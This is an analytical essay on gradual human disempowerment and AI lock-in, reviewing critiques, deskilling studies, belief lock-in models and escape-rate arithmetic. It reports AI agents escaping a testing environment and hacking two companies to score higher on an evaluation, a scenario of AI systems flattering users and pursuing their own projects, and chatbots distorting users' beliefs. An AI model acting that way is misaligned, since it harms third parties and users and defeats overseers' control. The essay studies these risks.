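*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that they would lose control of the economy. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the humans who own capital. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. For example, if AI systems earned 80 per cent of all income, a 60 per cent tax on their earnings would raise people's share from 20 per cent to 68 per cent.

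Owning capital is not always enough to keep power, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Suppose a family's land gains 3 per cent in value each year while the country's total wealth grows by 30 per cent. After ten years the family is a third richer, but its share of the country's wealth has fallen by 90 per cent. The family could avoid this by owning a small part of every company and letting AI manage its investments, as the critique suggests, but families with nothing to invest could not.

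Those families would need redistribution, which Kulveit and colleagues think would only shift the problem from the economy to the state. Governments currently need their citizens' taxes. If citizens lived on government payments instead, they would need the government more than it needed them, and it could threaten to stop the payments. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after citizens, but the tax would make governments depend more on AI for revenue. Giving people shares in companies rather than monthly payments might make their income harder to take away, though only while courts protected their property.

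People without wages would still be better off with redistribution than without it. But citizens would also need some way to keep control of the government that pays them.

### Whether anyone would keep power

Even if most people lost their influence, the leaders of governments and AI companies might not. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that only a few dozen people in a few countries and companies would need to coordinate. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would know they were about to lose control. They would also deal with one another often enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The paper's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

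This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but if only a few hundred owners and officials kept their power, the rest of the population would still be unable to change course. According to the critique, this could happen without anybody plotting it, because elites might let competition continue. The main difference is that somebody could still order a change, though citizens would have to persuade elites who no longer needed them.

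AI might also strengthen ordinary citizens. The critique suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues also propose such *AI delegates*. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight, explain the bill's effects on its user and negotiate with other people's delegates. This could help citizens notice problems, devise remedies and agree on them.

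It would do less for citizens' ability to act, since good advice doesn't give them leverage. They would also need to set their delegates' goals, check their work and replace them, as the town needed to with its water engineer. If the company that supplies the delegates can change their behaviour with an update, it controls them more than their users do. But the critique is right that handing decisions to AI isn't always a loss. A well-aligned system might make better decisions than people and give them more control over the results.

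The critique also argues that AI might not stay only slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems working on alignment might either solve the problem or turn out to be so badly misaligned that they sabotage the work. The second outcome would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

The critique tests its own scepticism by describing a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects, even worthless ones. A minority buy truthful systems, but others take their warnings as attacks and ignore them. People could still find out what is happening, but most prefer not to. The critique calls this scenario more convincing than expected, although still much less worrying than a deliberate seizure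 of power.

### Whether economy, culture and state keep one another in check

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion influences governments, so one may correct the failures of another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, which suggests that correction is possible, even if slow. But it relied on doctors, campaigners and voters whom politicians couldn't ignore, and if premises 2 and 3 are true, such people will have less influence.

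One small example of AI helping to spread a cultural pattern is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about them, so the character entered the text used to train later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, could then reproduce it after a few lines of prompting. However, Sydney did little harm, and people were able to correct the pattern because companies usually adjust their products to suppress it.

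*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will keep shaping culture as its audience, even if AI systems produce most of it. It also predicts that people who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are doing well. People's influence as an audience is strongest if they remain rich enough for producers to care what they want. If they depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on them, their influence over culture is less secure too. Premise 4 describes this kind of connection, but doesn't establish how strong the effect would be.

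### Whether the loss would be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. So the first four premises, even if true, don't establish the fifth.

A gradual process gives people time to learn and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that we will understand the problem much better once it begins, may have powerful AI to help us, and will have very strong reasons to act if everyone is losing power. It therefore suggests leaving much of the work on the problem until later.

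Waiting is risky if people lose the means to respond before they see the harm. Relative disempowerment might come with rapid growth, better public services and less crime. By the time people wanted to reverse it, an automated police force might be able to predict protests and break them up. A country might also fall behind its rivals if it alone returned decisions to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by getting round it.

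These are reasons to think that a point of no return could exist, but they don't show where it is or that we are bound to reach it. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the questions for future research, and they think people can still intervene. Premise 5 is the least well supported of the five, yet the conclusion that a bad period would become lock-in depends on it.

### Accumulating damage and short-sighted government

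*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual path to catastrophe. On the usual *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe. On Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. For example, forged videos might destroy trust in the news and cyberattacks might weaken the banks, until society collapses after a power cut it could otherwise have handled.

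The two gradual accounts differ mainly in how they end. Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse, but in the one by Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their influence while shops stayed stocked and trains kept running. Measures to help society survive shocks might prevent the collapse without giving people any more control.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) focuses on how governments lose the ability to correct themselves. *Policy myopia* means attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, larger problems. Sahoo proposes three mechanisms that reinforce one another. First, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make governments react to the latest outrage. Second, repeated emergencies take money and experts away from long-term work, so governments hand more decisions to AI and get worse at making decisions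 themselves. Third, the AI systems keep acting on the values people originally gave them, even after people's values have changed, because nobody has the expertise to challenge the systems.

In our terms, a government first gets worse at noticing slow problems, then at devising responses, and ends up unable to act on its citizens' new values. The order is plausible, but Sahoo's model doesn't demonstrate that the loss is irreversible. As printed, its equation for human capacity, C, is

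C(next) = C × (1 − δD − αu)

Here D is the share of decisions that people delegate, and u is 1 when they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09 a year. Every term reduces capacity, and none represents learning. A government that delegated a tenth of its decisions and kept using its capacity would still lose half of it in about 86 years, then keep declining. In the toy model of the town, practice restores capacity, and the same government's capacity would settle at 0.9. Sahoo also reports that thorough reforms would let capacity recover, but capacity can't rise in the printed equation.

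The historical evidence has problems too. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 to about 52 per cent of all federal spending. These percentages can't be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year.

Sahoo's proposals don't depend on these figures. One is to protect budgets for long-term work so emergencies can't use them up. Another is to have people make some important decisions themselves, even when AI would be faster, so they stay in practice. Sahoo also warns that a formal right to challenge AI decisions could make things worse if challenges almost never succeeded, because it would reassure people without giving them any control.

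### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out much of how societies change. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows or reverses it. He also says their accounts treat people as onlookers while companies and governments automate. In practice, he argues, people who feel threatened form movements, which in turn provoke opponents.

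The Luddites broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI, and other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt the data that AI systems learn from. Jedlička expects resistance to grow if AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ.

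People may even respond before the technology arrives. Jedlička suggests that fear of very powerful AI could lead people to prevent it. This would be the reverse of a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which expectations about AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

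Jedlička is right that a model with only reinforcing feedback will exaggerate how smoothly people lose control. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and give reasons why resistance might fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee success with AI.

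The two accounts may therefore disagree mostly about timing. Strikes are powerful while employers need workers, and protests while the police might refuse to attack them. People who resist early enough may keep the influence that makes resistance possible, but Jedlička's historical examples are much less reassuring if people wait until AI has replaced the workers and the police.

### The response in the summer of 2026

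Several events in 2026 support Jedlička's claim that people will respond. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment. The agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its models.

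A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help countries work together on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. A day after the letter appeared, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

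At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

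These events count against the idea that everyone will watch passively. People inside the companies noticed a danger, and managers stopped some valuable work, at least for a while. But the clearest trigger was a sudden break-in with identifiable victims. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an event like that, so a company that reacts quickly to a security breach could still miss a slow loss of human influence. This fits Sahoo's worry that governments focus mainly on visible crises.

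The events are also better evidence about some parts of response capacity than others. The letter shows wide agreement among people who work on AI that they may need to slow down, but its signatories ask for tools to do so because suitable ones don't yet exist. A company can pause its own training, but its competitors may continue. Axios describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer a general slowdown but fears losing ground if it slows down alone. The accord brings several competitors together, but it does little to remove that fear because nobody can enforce it.

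The employees who signed the letter also had leverage over executives that most people lack, because their companies still needed them to build AI. According to the letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, the employees could lose that leverage too.

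## Evidence on whether reliance on AI weakens response capacity

The toy model of the town and the argument for gradual disempowerment both assume that people who rely on a capable system get worse at managing without it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on chatbot users, doctors and programmers. Most of their evidence is about whether individuals can still do a task unaided, and much less of it is about whether groups can still reach decisions.

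### Noticing: a belief that feeds on itself

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a population could become unable to notice that it is wrong. A chatbot learns what people believe from what they write, and people learn from the chatbot. If each treats the other as an independent source, both grow more confident without any new evidence.

Suppose 100 people in a town are estimating how much solvent is in their well. Every week, each person takes a slightly inaccurate reading and tells an AI adviser what they now believe. The adviser pools these beliefs and announces the result, which each person combines with their own readings. They forget that the announcement already includes what they told the adviser earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the adviser, which makes its next announcement even more confident.

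Whether this gets out of hand depends on the quantity

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Here N is the number of agents including the AI, so N − 1 is the number of people. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is the factor by which old confidence grows or shrinks each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the factor is 0.64. After ten round trips, only about a hundredth of the echo is left, and new readings determine what people believe. With both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and the echo is 38 times as strong after ten round trips. It outgrows the new readings, which accumulate only at a steady rate.

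The critical value of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, people's beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards the truth, but people became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

A false value may still be close to the truth, though. The theorem shows only that people above the threshold will almost certainly not end up exactly right. They lock in roughly an average of their early readings, which could be quite accurate if 100 people made independent errors. The danger is greater if the early readings share an error or if the truth changes later. The model treats the truth as fixed, but its arithmetic suggests that a town already convinced its water was clean would barely react if solvent got into the water a year later.

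The threshold may be harder to cross than it looks. With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1, but people may give less weight to each voice as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. The model also leaves out two sources of correction, since people check facts and AI systems gain some of their abilities from sources other than human opinion.

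### What simulated and real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in ordinary language, in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised everyone's opinions. The simulated people then revised their views, following instructions about how much to trust the authority. On all four topics, their views converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

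The experiment shows what language models do when instructed to trust a summary of their own opinions. Real people also have other sources of information. The simulated people received no new evidence about the topic, so the experiment couldn't test whether evidence would have changed their minds.

To study real usage, the researchers used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and focused on the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, if the concepts in a set of messages are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. By this measure, users' messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, while those to GPT-3.5-turbo became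 more diverse.

A second test used three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most influences on what people write about change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of these dates suggests that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards all three times. The researchers then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between them. The estimated effect of new versions on diversity was again negative on all six measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not.

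Even if the new versions did reduce diversity, this wouldn't establish the feedback loop. A new version might be better at certain tasks, so that people used it for a narrower range of things. Showing the loop would require tracing beliefs from users into a model's training and back to users. OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell.

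Two people can use the same concepts to argue opposite sides, so a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that people hold false beliefs or have run out of alternatives. A more direct test of how well people generate responses would give an unfamiliar problem to groups with and without a history of using AI, then count the different workable solutions each group produced.

AI can also help people notice things they would have missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 participants, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the work of reading the scans by 44 per cent. But in smaller studies, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In a trial with written cases, access to GPT-4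 barely changed doctors' scores (76 per cent with it and 74 without), although the model alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors in the smaller studies deferred to the AI when they shouldn't have, and those in the GPT-4 trial could have scored much higher by deferring to it. A population that relies on AI to notice problems therefore needs people who can judge when to defer to it.

### Acting: doctors who lose their assistant

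During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors did without this help once they were used to it. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after.

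*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study, produced a different result. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after starting to use AI |
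|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while they had AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Something besides lost skill may have affected the Polish results, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had become so inattentive that AI couldn't make up for it. But the centres were also much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first, because the suspension of Poland's national screening programme let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Adjusting for patients' age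 and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after AI arrived, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

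The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The study also had no group that worked without AI throughout.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors worked without it for the whole last phase. Doctors might look less carefully when they are used to having help, then readjust once they know it has gone. If so, the Polish doctors would have picked up a bad habit without losing their skill. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it matters for lock-in because people can drop a habit much faster than they can relearn a skill.

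Testing it would require measuring recovery, which neither study did. Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors beyond the first few months. Pedersen and colleagues tested people after taking AI away, but found no loss to recover from. We therefore can't use these studies to estimate the rates of forgetting and relearning that the toy model depends on, or to tell whether doctors have a threshold like the town's.

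### Acting: skills that never form

A population can also lose a skill because newcomers never learn it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used a certain Python library. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, then took a quiz on it without AI. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the Polish study.

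The programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they learned less. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives their average quiz score as 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People need this skill to check an AI system's work, so the experiment is relevant to their ability to notice problems as well as to act on them. Shen and Tamkin think that those without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

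How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
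| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

This suggests that people can get help from AI and still learn. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the experiment is about learning something new and doesn't show how AI affects programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). He is right, but learning something new is much of what a population has to do when it meets an unfamiliar problem. A bigger limitation is that the quiz came straight after the tasks. The gap might have narrowed or widened after a week of working with the library.

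In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about 25 per cent did. In the toy model, a town can protect its skills by keeping enough decisions for itself. That may be hard in practice, since these participants used AI even when the rules of a paid study required them to work without it for an hour.

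Beginners also learn skills from experienced people. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because AI had already answered the question. They still asked about business rules and the design of whole systems. The change gives senior colleagues fewer chances to see what a beginner has misunderstood, though it may be a better use of everyone's time. Some juniors protect themselves with a rule, such as never using a function unless they understand why it is there. The interviews record a few people's views of their own learning and do not measure how much they know.

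### Agreeing and deciding

People can't reach a sound agreement if they have misjudged the facts or no longer know what they want. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of these problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, half of them at Anthropic, call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. An AI system rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user in these ways, so nobody had to read users' messages.

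Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, it confirmed people's beliefs that they were being watched or had a divine mission. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that people appeared to send unchanged. The researchers rated the potential for such problems as moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

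The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users regretting a message because it "wasn't me". They found signs that people had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but they are less certain than that figure suggests, because the scale had only four levels and a "mild" case that the AI called "moderate" counted as agreement.

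The study provides little evidence on whether people are losing the ability to decide for themselves. It covers single conversations, so it can't show whether the same person decides less well a year later, and it doesn't compare chatbot users with people who asked a friend or nobody. Moderate and severe cases became more common among user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed too.

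Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, which could be a problem if companies train their systems on such ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them if they ever convinced him. Suppose a system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, and gains 100 points each time after that because he now likes them. After three exchanges its total is 100 points, so training it to maximise his total satisfaction rewards it for changing what he wants.

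Training a system to satisfy only Bob's original wishes would avoid this, but if he already believed in conspiracies at the start, the system would keep supplying them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their result about incentives is theoretical and doesn't show that any existing chatbot has done this to its users.

There is also evidence that AI can help groups agree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with several thousand people in Britain. A language model read what members of a small group had written about a political question, drafted a statement they might all accept, and revised it in response to their criticism. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A tool like this might have helped the town that couldn't choose between a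 filter and a pipeline. But the experiments tested agreement with the model's help, so they don't show whether groups that used it for years would get better or worse at settling disputes without it.

### Is AI lock-in already in progress?

In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jaeho Kim and three colleagues argue that excessive reliance on AI makes people lose skills and become less able to function independently, and leaves whole systems vulnerable if the AI becomes unavailable or someone tampers with it. They call this *AI lock-in*. They think it is already emerging among individuals, in societies and at the level of nations, and that a conflict between countries could make it much worse.

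The claim about individuals has some support. The programming experiment shows that AI can stop people from learning something in the first hour, and the Polish study suggests that experts may get worse at working without AI. But the Norwegian study found no such decline. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI in medicine comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

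Kim and colleagues rely on detailed scenarios when they discuss societies and nations. These scenarios can show where a country might be vulnerable, but none of the studies above measured whether a hospital, a ministry or an economy could cope if its AI systems failed. Companies and governments may well still be growing more dependent on AI, since dependence could increase without anyone testing for it.

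Whether lock-in has begun also depends on what the term means. Kim and colleagues urge people to act before these dependencies become entrenched and irreversible, which implies that people can still reverse them. They use "lock-in" to mean a growing dependence, which could well be in progress. A stricter definition is an event after which far fewer long-run futures remain probable, and none of this evidence shows that such an event has begun.

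### From one person's skill to a population's capacity

People can lose a skill without their population losing anything it needs. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. That seems right for one driver, but for a country the answer depends on whether enough sailors and pilots could still find their way if the satellites failed. Only some people need to keep such a skill, but the country needs to know who they are and whether they are training successors.

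The reverse can also happen, with every individual doing better while the population does worse. Suppose twenty inspectors check the same water supply, and each has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a new pollutant. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 99.9 per cent. Then suppose they all adopt an AI system that would spot it 60 per cent of the time, and they stop looking for anything it doesn't flag. Each inspector is now twice as likely to spot the pollutant, but the chance that anyone does has fallen to 60 per cent because they all miss the same things. A study of individual inspectors would show an improvement, and researchers would find the problem only by checking whether people who use the same system make the same mistakes.

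Studies of individuals could also be improved. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends testing people without AI, after a delay, and on tasks that differ from those they practised. It also recommends recruiting enough participants to detect a realistic effect and, where possible, assigning AI use at random, because people who choose to rely on AI may differ from those who don't. To study recovery, researchers would also need to take AI away from some participants, let them practise, and test them several times over the following months.

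Qiu and colleagues suggest studying beliefs with a browser extension that changes what a chatbot tells randomly chosen users. Researchers could then see whether those users' opinions become more alike, and whether contrary evidence still changes their minds. A similar experiment could give some committees an AI mediator for a year and then ask all the committees to settle a new dispute without one.

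None of these tests covers all four parts of response capacity at once. A hospital or a waterworks could test all four with a drill. Its staff would work without AI for a week and face a simulated fault without warning, while observers recorded how long they took to notice it, propose remedies, choose one and carry it out. Repeating the drill each year with different faults would show whether the organisation was losing its capacity. If it was, managers could give staff a few months of practice and run the drill again to see how much capacity they had regained.

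## Whether a lock-in that nobody maintains can last

An organisation that has lost its skills may recover by accident, even if nobody runs drills. A new manager might happen to care about training, or the AI supplier might go bankrupt and leave the staff to relearn the work. It may seem that, given enough centuries, some accident is bound to free any population from lock-in.

The doubt that a lock-in can last if nobody maintains it is one version of a common objection to worrying about lock-in. The objection is that empires fall, religions split, and later generations rewrite constitutions meant to last for ever, so the effects of anything we do now will presumably fade too. MacAskill's Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence discusses this as the view that effects "wash out". An action's effects have washed out by a certain date if the action makes no predictable difference, or a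 negligible one, to how good things are at any later time.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. He also doubts that the effects of all past events have faded, because early inventions made later technology arrive sooner and each following generation richer. Farming has also lasted about ten thousand years, longer than any empire, although nobody set out to preserve it.

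### What has ended regimes so far

Whether society could settle like the roulette ball depends on what has kept it moving. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have been unstable, and argue that each could disappear:

| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government |
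| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that never die |
| New technology and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Running out of major things to invent |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers stage a coup, or let one succeed | Loyal AI systems that replace soldiers and officials |

Outsiders can unsettle a regime without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Caplan also thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

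In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a defence of the idea that AI could make this century decisive, Karnofsky adds other sources of change. Governments can't see or control everything, droughts and shortages disrupt their plans, and many governments want to improve things. He thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these. Competition between societies seems to him the hardest source of change to remove, because governments with advanced technology could still attack one another. That competition might end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack.

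Removing most of these sources of change is not enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose war, succession, new technology and rebellion each have a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year. Together they end it after about 25 years on average. If three of them disappear, the average rises only to 100 years.

MacAskill's broader claim is that societies are easy to shape early on and become rigid later. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of his book on the long-term future, calls this contentious. MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

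### How long a lock-in lasts

The *escape rate* is the chance per unit of time that a locked-in state ends. Let h₁ be the chance that it ends in the first period, h₂ the chance that it ends in the second if it survived the first, and so on. Its chance of surviving n periods is then

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If the escape rate is 10 per cent in every period, the chance that a lock-in survives 20 periods is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. This chance keeps shrinking towards zero with more periods, so the lock-in is certain to end eventually. The same is true of any constant rate above zero, however small.

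But suppose the escape rate halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The state then has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If it does end, it will most likely end in the first few periods.

As long as escape is never certain in any one period, a state can last for ever only if its escape rates add up to a finite total. In the halving case, they add up to 20 per cent. A falling rate is not always enough. If the rate in each period is 10 per cent divided by the number of the period (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total grows without limit, so the state must end, although this may take an extremely long time.

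| How the escape rate changes | Chance of surviving 20 periods | Chance of surviving 1,000 periods | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 12% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the period | 69% | 47% | 0 |
| Halves each period, but never falls below 0.1% | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| Halves each period without limit | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The third row is probably the most realistic of the falling rates, because some dangers don't depend on what the society does. For example, Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity's potential. A locked-in society that faced only that risk would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. They expect a society run by AI systems to be sturdier, since its machines could survive years without sunlight.

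### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill describes one way the escape rate could fall. At first, the leaders of a new world government might only be able to make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he adds that bad lock-in could develop gradually like this "without anyone initially having some grand long-term plan". The point of no return might therefore come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

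If the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stretch, they have a 12 per cent chance of getting through twenty, just as before. But because each stretch is now twice as long as the last, twenty of them add up to more than ten million years. Even so, the leaders' chance of lasting for ever is zero unless the risk per stretch also keeps falling.

These leaders have no long-term plan, but they intend to keep power at every stage and work to counter whatever threatens it. For a lock-in to become more secure without anyone trying to secure it, something else has to lower the escape rate.

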